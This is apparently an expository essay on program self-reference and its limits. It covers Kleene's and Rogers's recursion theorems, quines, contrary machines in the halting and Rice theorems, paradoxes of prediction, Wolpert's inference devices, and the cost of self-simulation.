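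*Machine Self-Reference* emphasizes that the robot draws its copy outside itself, on the writing board. A program would use its working memory instead. External memory is enough if someone else supplies an accurate copy, as the designer does for von Neumann's machine, but this does not explain how a program could obtain its text by itself.

A program can generate its own text even without room for a complete copy. For example, it can find any character of the 41-character quine from its position. Characters 1 to 4 are the start of the stored string. Characters 5 and 27 are quotation marks, with the whole string between them, and the last 14 characters come from the end of the string, with one percent sign dropped. A program can therefore compare an input with its own text one character at a time, using little more than a counter and never making a complete copy.

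Generation stops the regress because a finite program can determine every character of its own text without storing them all. Outside memory holds as much of the result as a given use requires, from a single character at a time to the whole text. Every example uses both generation and outside memory, since even a counter is stored outside the program's text. Neither gives the program a description of its complete running state, which is still subject to Breuer's limit on self-measurement.

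### Two programs that check each other

*Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) quotes Jones as doubting that the theorem would prove as useful in computer science as the specialiser, which programmers use to speed up software. Imamura's *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes a practical use. When two computers exchange confidential data, each may need proof that the other is running the right program. Security hardware can provide a signed fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if any part of the program does. Each program then needs the other's correct fingerprint for comparison. But writing A's fingerprint into B changes B's fingerprint, and writing B's new fingerprint into A changes A's, so the corrections never end.

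The usual solutions get the fingerprints from an outside source, such as a trusted third party. Imamura instead uses Raymond Smullyan's extension of Kleene's theorem to several programs. Both programs contain the same block of data describing the pair. Each program rebuilds the other's exact text from this block and computes the fingerprint itself. In one test, a joint template of 0.9 kilobytes became two programs of 3.4 kilobytes each, and rebuilding and fingerprinting the text took less than a tenth of a second. When the hardware measured a complete software image instead of the text, rebuilding that image took about seven seconds.

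A program that has rebuilt the text can examine the code, which it could not identify from an outside fingerprint alone. It can also rebuild its own text and compare that text's fingerprint with the one from the hardware. The quine with an added comment has no such check. Imamura notes that the check detects faulty builds and mismatched installations but does not protect a program that an attacker already controls. The tests were also limited, since one ran on a software emulator of the security chip and the other computed the fingerprints but left out the signed exchange between the machines. With the current tools, changing either program also requires regenerating and reinstalling both.

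### What self-knowledge costs

In theory, a program can obtain its own text with little extra computation. Case reports a result from his 1994 book with James Royer that holds for any natural programming system with an efficient numbering of its programs. Getting from *p* to *e* takes time proportional to the length of *p*. Program *e* rebuilds its text once and then does what *p* does, and its running time is at most a constant multiple of the length of *p* plus the running time of *p*.

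However, the constant can be large. Jones tried Kleene's construction and a variant by Moss in a very simple language and found the resulting programs "large and slow". With Moss's variant, even a small *p* needed between 20,000 and 40,000 preparatory steps before the program looked at its input. The program builds its whole text first even if *p* ignores the text and only returns *x*. Many of these steps are spent copying text symbol by symbol. In a language that can refer to a stored text without copying it, the preparation takes a fixed number of steps however long *p* is.

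Running its own text slows a program more than just reading it. Kleene's theorem can give a language recursion, in which a program solves a problem by using itself to solve a smaller version. To compute the factorial of 5, which is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the program obtains its own text, simulates it on 4 and multiplies the result by 5. The simulated program simulates itself on 3, and so on. If simulating one step takes ten real steps, a step five levels down takes 100,000. Jones and colleagues found in 1989 that the running time grew exponentially with the input. This is compatible with Case and Royer's bound, because the running time of *p* already includes the simulation.

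They fixed this by adding to the language a symbol that stands for the text of the running program. Their programs ran on an interpreter, a program that reads another program's text and carries it out, so the text was always available, though it once again came from outside the program. The time to compute the factorial then grew only in proportion to the input, but every program had to run on the interpreter, even those that didn't use their own text.

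### What self-knowledge buys

Case's robot that accepts every number up to 2^1000 is an instance of a general theorem about short programs. For any computable function *H* from whole numbers to whole numbers, however fast it grows, some program accepts a finite set with more than *H*(*s*) members, where *s* is the program's length in bits. By Kleene's theorem, a program can measure its own text, as the robot measures its drawing, and accept the *H*(*s*) + 1 numbers from 0 to *H*(*s*). Case compares this to a game in which one player chooses *H* and the other replies with a program that beats it.

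One can get the theorem's result without self-knowledge, so the theorem does not show that self-knowledge makes programs more compact than they could otherwise be. Suppose *H* never decreases and a program accepts every number up to *H*(2,000). If the instructions take 1,000 bits and the number 2,000 takes another 11, the program has 1,011 bits and accepts more than *H*(1,011) numbers. The programmer only has to choose a number comfortably larger than the program's length. Self-reference removes the need to estimate that length. Case says that everything computable can be computed without self-reference, and that the benefits of self-reference are short proofs, short programs and winning strategies in such games.

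Fenner uses the same strategy in a proof by contradiction. Suppose a computable function could take any program that accepts a finite set of texts and return an upper limit on how many it accepts. A program could then obtain its own text, use the function to compute its own limit *n*, and accept every text of at most *n* characters, including the empty one. There are at least *n* + 1 of these texts, so the limit would be wrong and no such function can exist.

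By a related argument, no computable procedure can turn every program into its shortest equivalent. If one existed, a program could use it to list shortest programs until it found one longer than itself, and then behave exactly like that one. The listing program would then be a shorter equivalent of a program that has no shorter equivalent, which is a contradiction.

### Fixed points and Rogers's theorem

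A fixed point of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged. Halving has the fixed point 0, while adding one has none among the whole numbers. Hartley Rogers proved that for every computable function *f* that turns programs into programs, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. The two texts may differ, so the fixed point is one of behaviour. For example, suppose we number all programs and let *f* add one to a program's number. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) points out that for some *e*, the programs numbered *e* and *e* + 1 compute the same function. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare conclude that no computable transformation changes the behaviour of every program.

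Fenner derives each theorem from the other. Rogers's theorem follows from Kleene's by way of a program that obtains its own text *e*, computes *f*(*e*) and runs the result on its input. In the other direction, *f* turns any text *t* into spec(*p*, *t*), a program that treats *t* as if it were its own text. The fixed point *e* behaves like spec(*p*, *e*), so it uses its own text as *p* specifies.

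Some authors confuse the two theorems because they are so similar. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, states Rogers's theorem under Kleene's name and treats quines as a direct consequence. This does no harm in ordinary languages, but Case and Moelius (2012), in *Program Self-Reference in Constructive Scott Subdomains*, showed that the theorems differ for programming systems in general, meaning systems that can compute every computable function and have a computable interpreter. Rogers's theorem holds in every such system where Kleene's does, but some systems satisfy only Rogers's. Of the two, only Kleene's theorem guarantees quines. Case and Moelius conclude that Kleene's theorem captures program self-reference better.

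The reason may be that deriving Rogers's theorem from Kleene's requires only that the system can compute whatever is computable, while the reverse derivation also requires a specialiser, which a system may lack. For instance, deriving a quine from Rogers's theorem requires a computable way to turn any text into a program that prints it.

A system can compute every computable function and still lack Kleene's theorem, so that ability alone does not guarantee self-reference. Python becomes such a system if every program must end with the comment `#a` or `#b`, and the interpreter is changed so that a program runs forever if it starts without input and is about to print exactly its own text, including the comment. The altered language can still compute everything Python can, because if the rule blocks the version of a program that ends in `#a`, the version that ends in `#b` produces the same output,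 which is not its own text. But the language has no quines, so Kleene's theorem fails in it. It also has no general specialiser, because choosing the right ending can require knowing what a program will print. Case calls systems without the theorem "not-so-natural", and programmers are unlikely to encounter one by accident.

A control structure is a way of making new programs out of given ones. Self-reference is one, and so is if-then-else, which makes a program do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. Royer proved that neither can be built from the other, but that together they are enough to build every control structure.

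His result concerns the constructive form of Kleene's theorem, in which a procedure finds *e* from *p*. In the weaker form, *e* exists but there may be no general procedure for finding it. Case and Moelius (2011) proved that no control structure that depends only on what its component programs compute, such as if-then-else, can complement the weaker form in this way. Some control structures that also depend on the texts of their components can complement it.

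Everyday programming languages have both of Royer's ingredients, so a program can obtain its own text, give it to another program meant to predict behaviour, and use if-then-else to do the opposite of the prediction.

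## What a machine that knows its own program still cannot predict

By the halting theorem, no predictor can always tell from a program's text whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a program called a contrary machine could obtain the prediction about itself and do the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

### Asking a predictor about oneself

Case proves the theorem with his robot and mirror. Suppose someone proposes a candidate predictor C. It takes the diagram of any machine and shows YES on a screen to mean that the machine will halt, or NO to mean that it will run forever. A designer then builds a machine called L_C, which has a copy of C inside it and works as follows:

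1. L_C obtains its own complete diagram, from a mirror or by Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. It gives the diagram to its copy of C and waits for the answer.
3. If the answer is YES, it enters an endless loop. If the answer is NO, it stops.

If C answers YES about L_C, then L_C runs forever and C is wrong. If C answers NO, then L_C stops and C is also wrong. If C never answers, then L_C waits forever and C has failed to give the correct answer, NO. So C fails on at least one machine, and the same argument applies to every other candidate.

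One candidate simulates a program for a million steps and answers YES if the program has stopped by then and NO otherwise. Its contrary machine begins by simulating itself for a million steps. Since simulating a step takes at least one real step, the simulated machine is still running its own simulation when the million steps run out. The candidate therefore answers NO, and the contrary machine then stops, so the answer is wrong.

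Case treats this proof, too, as a two-player game, and the designer of L_C wins because L_C can depend on C. C fails even though it has the complete diagram of L_C. Anyone who has worked out that C never answers about L_C knows that L_C runs forever. One could add this fact to C as a special case, but the improved predictor would have its own contrary machine.

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable is usually credited to Turing. According to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), his 1936 arguments all go through a harder question, whether a machine that prints digits will keep printing them forever. Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis was the first to use the term "halting problem". According to the article, it is still reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

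### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No general procedure can determine from a program's text whether the program has such a property.

We can prove this too with a contrary machine. Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether a program computes a strictly increasing function. Let *a* be a program that doubles its input, which has the property, and *b* a program that always outputs 0, which lacks it. Now build a program that obtains its own text and gives it to D. If D answers YES, the program behaves like *b*, and if D answers NO, it behaves like *a*. Either way, D is wrong. The same proof works for any other property of this kind, with a different *a* and *b*.

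Rice's theorem therefore covers most of what one would want to know about a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever outputs 0 or computes the same function as another program. It does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as how many lines it has. It also does not apply to questions with a time limit, since one can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

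*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) illustrates the difference with a deterministic, immortal person. A sufficiently detailed simulation could show what he will do in any given year. But it may not show whether he will *ever* say the word "abibliophobia". If he hasn't said it after 1,000 simulated years, he might still say it in year 1,001, and if he never says it, running the simulation longer will never settle the question.

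### Machines that can be predicted

The halting theorem rules out a single predictor that is right about whether each machine halts. Every machine still has some predictor that is right about it, either the one that always answers YES or the one that always answers NO, but the difficulty is knowing which one to use.

Some machines can predict themselves correctly. A program might announce "I will print 1" and then print 1. The announcement could be fixed, or the program could base it on its own code by obtaining its text and reading the number from the last instruction. Neither version leads to a contradiction, because the program does not do the opposite of what it announces.

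Machines with finite memory are even more predictable. The halting theorem concerns machines that can use as much memory as they need, such as a Turing machine with its endless tape. A deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory and no input has only 2^*n* possible states, and each state determines the next. Within 2^*n* steps, the machine must either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence of states forever.

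With *n* = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible states. An observer can run a copy of the machine and count its steps. If the copy has not stopped after 1,048,575 steps, it never will. The copy takes up 20 bits and the counter another 20, so the observer needs 40 bits of working memory, plus room for its own instructions. At a million steps a second, the run takes at most about a second.

The 20-bit machine cannot apply this method to itself, because a copy of its state would fill its memory and leave no room for the counter. The larger observer can apply it to the 20-bit machine, but predicting whether the observer itself halts by this method would take a still larger observer. A Turing machine can use the method to determine whether any finite machine halts, because its tape has room for any copy and any counter. The Turing machine is not itself finite, so the finite case does not contradict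 the halting theorem.

In practice, the method soon becomes useless. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 69 billion bits, so its number of possible states has more than 20 billion digits. No observer could wait through that many states for a repetition, although a quicker argument might work for a particular program.

### A device that beeps when it should not

Whether a machine will ever stop is a question about an unlimited future, but philosophers have found a similar difficulty with predicting events at a fixed time. Victor Gijsbers, for example, describes a computer that has to predict whether a device will beep. The device receives the prediction and beeps if and only if the computer has predicted that it will not, so either prediction will be wrong.

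Ismael's *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016) adapts a paradox from the philosopher Michael Scriven and applies it to a person who makes it a policy to act against any prediction she hears. The case seems paradoxical because in a deterministic world, the laws and the present state fix everything that follows. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, often called Laplace's demon, that knows all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts at one moment. In a deterministic world, this intellect should be able to work out the entire future. Yet Ismael points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it is not difficult to show that a device that defies every prediction revealed to it is physically possible. If the demon had to reveal its prediction to such a device, even perfect knowledge of the device would not make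 the prediction correct.

Syrakos answers that the demon faces an impossible task, and that this has no bearing on determinism. He gives the example of a short program that reads a prediction, either "true" or "false", and outputs the opposite. Anyone who reads the code knows exactly what it will do with either input, but they can't type an input that matches the output, because no such input exists.

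He makes the same point with an equation. The solution of *x* − 1 = 0 is *x* = 1. Suppose that stating a predicted value *y* changes the equation to *x* − 1 = *y*. A correct prediction must also satisfy *y* = *x*, which would give *x* − 1 = *x*, and this has no solution. The true value is always one more than the stated value, and adding one has no fixed point. Gijsbers's device has no fixed point either, because it swaps "beep" and "silence".

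Including the predictor in the simulated system does not help. Syrakos imagines a computer that simulates its whole room, including itself, and then moves a block to indicate whether a domino will fall or stand. The block's new position causes the opposite of the predicted outcome. To simulate that move, the computer needs the prediction it has not yet finished. It could start from a guess and correct it in repeated runs, but the corrections would alternate forever, because assuming that the domino falls makes the simulation show it standing, and vice versa.

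An outside observer who knows how the device works and sees the computer predict silence can correctly predict a beep. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes this external predictability from embedded predictability. Determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all its future states, but not that a part of the universe could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* goes further and denies that determinism and predictability are logically connected for finite agents in the world, since chaos can defeat prediction in a deterministic world and parts of a non-deterministic world can be highly predictable.

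Syrakos also makes the stronger claim that a computer cannot predict its own complete future state, even if nothing contradicts the prediction. Suppose it could predict at twice the speed of events. Its memory at time *t* would represent its state at 2*t*, which would represent its state at 4*t*, and so on. A finite memory would then contain an infinite future, which he considers impossible unless the machine is idle and its state never changes.

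This argument rules out too much, because an isolated finite machine eventually repeats itself and its whole future can have a short description. Take a machine that cycles through the states 0, 1 and 2, starting at 0. Its state at time *t* is the remainder when *t* is divided by 3. Doubling that remainder, and subtracting 3 if the result is 3 or more, gives its state at time 2*t*. At time 4 the machine is in state 1, and doubling gives 2, its state at time 8. So its present state represents its later states, even though the machine is never idle. Syrakos makes a stronger point when he notes that a computer with other work to do has fewer bits left for representing itself, which follows from the counting bound.

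### Predictions that the subject does not see

The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay applied the problem to human choices. Suppose a scientist predicts a person's choice from the state of her brain. If she hears the prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state he used to make it, and she may choose differently. So a prediction that is correct if the scientist keeps it to himself may not be one she would have been right to believe. He might try to allow for the effect of telling her, and for some people and choices he would succeed. But if a prediction comes true only when she believes it, she makes no mistake by not believing it, even after he shows it to her.

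Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) turn this into a formal argument in *Uncomputability and free will*. They suppose that an algorithm A can predict whether any agent will choose 0 or 1, then construct an agent that runs A on itself and chooses the opposite of what A predicts. To avoid a contradiction, A must run forever on this agent without making a prediction. The derivation is sound, and the agent is a contrary machine. They also conclude that free will involves something beyond physics that no machine could simulate, but this doesn't follow, because the agent in their proof is an ordinary program.

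They report that MacKay denied any connection with Gödel or Turing, and Syrakos thinks that comparing the paradox with the halting problem has misled people. The questions are different, since the beep happens at a known time and halting may not. But in both cases the predictor fails in the same way, because its prediction reaches a system that does the opposite.

One remedy is to keep the prediction from reaching the system before it acts. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) objects that arguments from self-reference do not rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, as long as she does not tell him her prediction too early. She can put it in a sealed envelope that he opens after he has acted, or send him a cryptographic commitment, an encrypted message that she cannot alter afterwards and that he cannot read until she sends the key. Aaronson thinks that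 if she reliably predicted him this way, Bob's view of himself would probably change as radically as if he had known the predictions in advance.

Sealing the prediction in an envelope works against Gijsbers's device, which responds only to what it receives, but not against L_C, which contains a copy of C and can compute the prediction itself from the same data. For secrecy to help, Alice needs something that Bob cannot reproduce, such as more memory, more time or measurements he doesn't have. The observer of the 20-bit machine has such an advantage, because the machine doesn't have enough memory to run the observer's method.

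### Wolpert's inference devices

All these arguments treat the predictor as a program, or at least as something that calculates. The physicist David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) drops that assumption and proves limits that apply to anything that answers questions about a universe it is part of, whether by prediction, observation or memory. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a simpler version of the theory.

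An inference device is a pair of functions on the possible histories of the universe, each history running from beginning to end. The setup function gives the way someone has prepared the device, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The definition includes nothing else about the device, not even how it gets from the setup to the answer.

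Suppose the question concerns a variable, such as the sky at noon. The device infers the variable if, for each possible value, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does the variable have this value?" The guarantee must hold in every history in which the device has that setup. With the sky as the variable, Wolpert's smallest example has three histories:

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
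|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| *b* | 2 | no | cloudy |
| *c* | 1 | no | clear |

Setup 1 always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?", which is yes in history *a* and no in history *c*. Setup 2 occurs only in history *b*, where "no" is the right answer to "Will it be clear?" The device therefore infers the sky at noon. Under this definition, a device counts as inferring something even if it is right by accident. This makes Wolpert's negative results stronger, since a device that fails such an easy test would also fail a stricter one.

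His basic result is that for every device there is some variable it cannot infer. The proof takes the device's own answer as the variable. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. Either reply to "Is your answer yes?" would be correct, but the definition requires a setup that guarantees a correct answer for each question, so a program that correctly announces its own output is not a counterexample.

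The unanswerable question can also look like an ordinary question about the future. In a deterministic universe, each possible state at 11 o'clock in which the device displays "yes" evolves into a particular state at noon. Suppose the device is asked at 10 o'clock whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of these noon states. Because the laws are deterministic, this amounts to asking whether its answer at 11 will be something other than "yes". *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a blog post on the theorem, puts nearly the same question to the demon and compares it to the liar paradox.

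The result does not depend on chaos, quantum physics or the speed of the device. It holds even if the device answers after the event, or if someone has written the correct answer into its program beforehand. A team of demons with an overseer to choose among them would not help, because the whole team would count as one device with its own unanswerable question. Unlike Case's L_C, the device needs no description of itself, because whoever asks the question supplies the reference to the device's answer.

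Wolpert's theorem shows that every device has some variable that it can't infer, so no device can correctly infer everything about a universe that contains it. But Wolpert also proves that for every variable there is some device that infers it, so the theorem does not show that the weather, or any other particular variable, is impossible to predict.

If two devices have independent setups, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other, at most one of them can infer the other's answer. Call the devices Alice and Bob. To infer Alice's answer, Bob needs one setup in which his answer always matches hers and another in which it is always the opposite. The matching setup answers "Is Alice's answer yes?", and the opposite one answers "Is Alice's answer no?" Alice needs the same two kinds of setup to infer Bob's answer. If both devices had them, some history would combine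 Bob's matching setup with Alice's opposite one, and their answers in that history would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. Devices whose setups constrain each other can sometimes infer each other.

No two devices can each emulate the other in full, whether or not they are independent. For Alice to emulate Bob, Wolpert requires that, for every setup of Bob and each of the two questions about his answer, she has a setup that puts Bob in that setup and guarantees a correct answer. If the number of setups is finite, a counting argument proves that they can't do this to each other. Alice would need at least two setups for every one of Bob's, one per question, and Bob would need at least two for every one of hers, which is impossible. A full emulator has to be larger than what it emulates, as the observer of the 20-bit machine was.

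### Predicting how long one's predictions will last

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, December 2025) argues that a machine also cannot know, in general, when its predictions will stop being reliable. The paper combines Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what an agent can prove, with chaos, which limits how far ahead it can predict. The agent in the paper has a consistent reasoning system capable of arithmetic, a predictor with limited precision, and a model of the world that includes only part of the agent itself. Its environment is deterministic but chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially.

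If an initial error of size ε grows at the rate λ, the paper gives the time until it exceeds a tolerance δ as

*T* = (1/λ) log(δ/(*C*ε)),

where *C* is a constant. For example, let λ be 1 per day and let *C*ε be a millionth of the tolerance. Then *T* is the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8 days. Making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about 6.9 days. This part is standard, and Ganguly does not claim it as new.

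The new claim is that, for arbitrary chaotic environments, the agent's reasoning system cannot compute its own prediction horizon, the longest time for which its predictions stay within the tolerance. The claim is about predicting the agent's own accuracy rather than its actions. According to the proof sketch, the problem "relates to the halting problem" because the agent would have to check its predictor over an unlimited time and from every initial state. Proving the claim would require showing how an answer about the horizon could settle whether an arbitrary program halts, which the sketch does not do.

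If errors grow at least as fast as the paper's formula assumes, every prediction horizon is finite and cannot exceed *T*. An agent that knows λ, *C*, δ and ε can compute *T*, so it never has to check an unlimited future. Finding the exact horizon may still be difficult because there can be infinitely many initial states to consider, but this difficulty is separate from the halting problem.

The appeal to Gödel has a similar gap. His second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The paper applies the theorem to the statement that the predictor's error stays small on all trajectories at all times, and argues that for at least one agent this statement must be true but unprovable. But the paper also assumes that errors grow in a chaotic environment, which makes the statement false there. Even where such a statement is true, covering all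 trajectories and times does not make it unprovable, since many statements about all numbers can be proved in arithmetic.

A related result that doesn't involve chaos has a simple proof. For any program *q*, we can construct an environment that behaves exactly as the agent predicts until *q* stops, and differently from then on. The agent's predictions stay accurate forever if and only if *q* never stops. A method for computing prediction horizons in all computable environments would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

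## How long self-prediction takes

One can answer any question about what a program does within a time limit by running it for that long, and a machine that has its own program text can do this with a copy of itself. But the simulation takes time, and the machine also has to simulate what it does during that time.

### Simulations inside simulations

Suppose a machine simulates itself from its first step, and simulating one step takes ten real steps. For simplicity, ignore the time it needs to obtain its own text. After 1,000,000 steps, the machine has simulated the first 100,000 steps of its own run. In those 100,000 steps, the first simulated machine has itself simulated 10,000 steps. The second has simulated 1,000, and the third, fourth and fifth have simulated 100, 10 and 1. The sixth has taken only one step, which is not enough to simulate anything, so the nesting ends there.

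The regress is therefore finite at any given time. A seventh level appears after 10,000,000 steps and an eighth after 100,000,000. The inner levels do not slow the machine further, because the ten real steps per simulated step already include the work of running them.

However, the machine never gets a prediction from this simulation. At step 1,000,000 the simulation has only reached step 100,000, so it is 900,000 steps behind. By step 2,000,000 it is 1,800,000 behind. If the machine instead started the simulation from a snapshot of its present state, then ten steps later the simulation would have advanced one step and be nine behind. Even at full speed, with one real step for each simulated step, the simulation would stay behind by however long it took to start.

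### Why no general predictor is much faster

A cleverer predictor might not go through every step. For some programs this is easy, but no predictor can do it for all of them. Suppose someone claims to have a predictor P for programs that answer yes or no within 1,000,000 steps. If a program has not answered by then, its silence counts as a no. P takes the text of any program, along with its input, and always gives the right answer within 500,000 steps. We can then write a contrary machine with a deadline:

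1. It obtains its own text, which takes, say, 20,000 steps.
2. It runs P on this text and its input, which takes at most 500,000 steps.
3. It gives the opposite answer, which takes a few more steps.

The program finishes soon after step 520,000, well before the deadline, so P's prediction is wrong. If P took 990,000 steps instead, the program would run out of time before answering. A missing answer counts as a no, and P could correctly predict that. So the proof rules out predictors that are appreciably faster than the programs they predict, but not ones that save only a few steps.

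A very long P would also make the contrary program long, so the program would take more time to rebuild its own text. In the general theorem, the time limit T therefore grows with the length of the input. The contrary program's length doesn't depend on its input, so for long enough inputs the time it spends rebuilding its text is negligible compared with T.

This limit differs from the halting theorem because a predictor can always be correct by running the program until the deadline. The limit is an instance of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem is roughly that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. One problem that needs the extra time is predicting what an arbitrary program will answer within T steps.

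The extra time can be small. Aaronson notes that some program can use about *n*^2.0001 steps to simulate any program that takes *n*² steps. He concludes that Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob to predict him. But this comparison of growth rates applies to very large *n*. A simulator that spends ten steps on each simulated step needs 10*n*² steps, which is more than *n*^2.0001 until *n* reaches 10^10,000. For inputs of ordinary size, the extra time depends on how much the simulator slows down each step.

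An outsider with a fast enough computer can predict a program's decision before the program makes it, even if simulating the program takes ten times as many steps as running it. If Bob's program takes an hour to decide and Alice's computer is a hundred times as fast as his, she has his decision in six minutes. Bob can't get the same advantage by renting her computer and waiting for its answer before he decides. His decision would then depend on that answer, so the computer would have to predict a process that includes its own prediction.

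### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the theorem to what he calls deciders, meaning anything that takes in information, works on it and answers yes or no by a deadline. In his example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight. Lloyd numbers all the deciders and considers what each one answers when given its own number as the problem. A decider that always gave the opposite of these answers could not be on the list, because it would have to disagree with itself about its own number. So no one can compute all these answers within the deadline, and any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

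Lloyd draws a broader conclusion, that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". Predicting a decision takes anyone, including the decider, at least as much work as making it. He thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are determined. They don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through, and there is no general shortcut.

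The theorem rules out a method that is quick for every decider, but it allows quick predictions of many decisions. If a program counts to a million and then answers yes, anyone who reads its last line can predict the answer in a few steps, and so can the program itself if it obtains its own text. Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where he and his wife had lunch for years. He studied the menu at length and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew what he was going to order. He could have known too, by remembering his previous lunches.

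The same problem affects the test in the paper's title, a short questionnaire that a decider gives itself. The last question is whether it can predict its own decisions. According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes, after claiming to reason by computable steps and to be able to simulate themselves, is lying. His conclusion is fair if the question is about all of one's decisions, but many people could truthfully say they can predict what they will have for lunch.

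### Popper's calculator and external memory

A machine needs to know its starting state to predict its own future by simulation. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot keep complete and up-to-date information about its own state. If the machine writes down a full description of its present state, the writing changes the machine, so the description is out of date as soon as it is finished. The machine can add a correction, but writing it changes the machine again. According to Izolda Takács, who develops the argument, Popper also derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work.

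Popper's conclusion holds if the information must be a written-out record of everything in the machine, but not for information in general, because a much shorter record can be complete. If a machine follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, its program, its starting state and the number of steps it has taken determine its present state. The machine can obtain its program by Kleene's theorem and keep the number in a counter. If each cycle consists of one step of work and a fixed number of steps to update the counter, the count at the end of a cycle identifies the machine's exact state, including the counter. Twenty bits are enough to count a million cycles. The counting bound still holds because it concerns a machine that may be in any possible state, while this machine visits only the states on a single path.

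But the short record is slow to use. To find out what is in one square of its tape, the machine may have to simulate its whole history. If each simulated step takes ten real steps, the simulation takes ten times as long as the history did, and the square may have changed by the time it finishes. A machine that receives input also has to store all of it, so its record keeps growing.

More memory outside the machine provides room for the growing record and for the states of all six simulated machines in the first example. It does not make the machine faster, so at step 1,000,000 the simulation has still only reached step 100,000.

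External memory can save time only by preserving work that has already been done. If an identical machine did the same task yesterday and left its answer on a tape, today's machine can read in a few steps what took yesterday's machine a million steps to compute. But yesterday's machine had no answer to read, so the tape is a reliable prediction only if reading it doesn't change what today's machine does.

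Takács concludes from the paradox of self-prediction that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That conclusion is plausible only if scientific determinism includes embedded predictability. The machine with the counter is deterministic, and it cannot keep up with itself because of the rules it follows.

### Universes that simulate themselves

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on a computer. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether that computer could be in our own universe, so that we would be running the simulation we live in. He assumes that a Turing machine can compute the universe's behaviour, and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with as much memory as the program needs. He uses Kleene's recursion theorem to prove that such a universe can simulate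 itself exactly. The simulated universe contains the same people running the same program on a simulated computer, which simulates the universe again, and so on. Wolpert holds that all the copies of a person in this series are equally that person, so it makes no sense to ask which one is real.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, that simulating a universe from within is impossible however powerful computers become. It argues that an accurate simulation of a universe would contain a species that also wants to simulate its universe, which leads to a hierarchy of simulations. But the hierarchy alone does not make self-simulation impossible, since a machine that simulates itself for a million steps also produces a hierarchy, with only six levels.

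A better objection is that our universe may not have unlimited memory, in which case the counting bound would apply to it. Wolpert proves only that self-simulation is logically possible, and does not claim that our universe meets his conditions.

His result is also compatible with the time limit, because he does not require the simulation to keep up with events. He investigates how much longer the computer takes to simulate a period than the period itself lasts. If it takes ten years to simulate one, the computer works out the state of the universe in year 100 by about year 1,000. The people running it would get an accurate history of their universe, including the early stages of their own simulation, but no forecast.

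According to Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert shows that the mathematics doesn't require each level in a chain of simulations to be able to compute less than the one above it. A common argument that such chains must eventually end relies on that requirement. In the first example, the machine six levels down has the same program as the outermost one and can compute all the same things, but it is a million times slower because the outer machine has to take a million steps for each step the inner one takes. An endless chain of simulations is therefore consistent, but if each level is slower than the one above, it takes unlimited time for all the levels to appear.

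### Making do with less than a full simulation

The simplest way to get an answer out of self-simulation is to stop it after a fixed number of steps. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes such a program, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called "introspection". The program obtains its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem, simulates itself for at most T steps and stops. The limit is necessary because without it the program would never give an answer. The theorem also provides the unlimited program, since it covers programs that never finish. The paper is therefore wrong to say that the theorem would not apply without the limit because the simulation might never finish.

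An introspection program yields very little information if the run it simulates consists of more self-simulation. Simulating T steps takes more than T steps, so the simulation never reaches the end of the program's own run. It covers only the beginning, much of which may be preparation. In the simple language that Jones tested, for example, a simulation of 1,000 steps would show only a program starting to build its text.

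Self-simulation is more useful when the simulated run does something other than simulate itself. Lloyd gives his more advanced deciders a second input for this purpose. If this input is 0, the decider makes its decision. If it is the description of a decider, possibly its own, the decider simulates that one making its decision. The simulated run is then an ordinary decision with no simulation inside it. If the decision takes 1,000 steps, simulating it takes 10,000. Simulating is slower than deciding, but it can be worthwhile for a robot, which could learn from the simulation that its program would drive it off a ledge.

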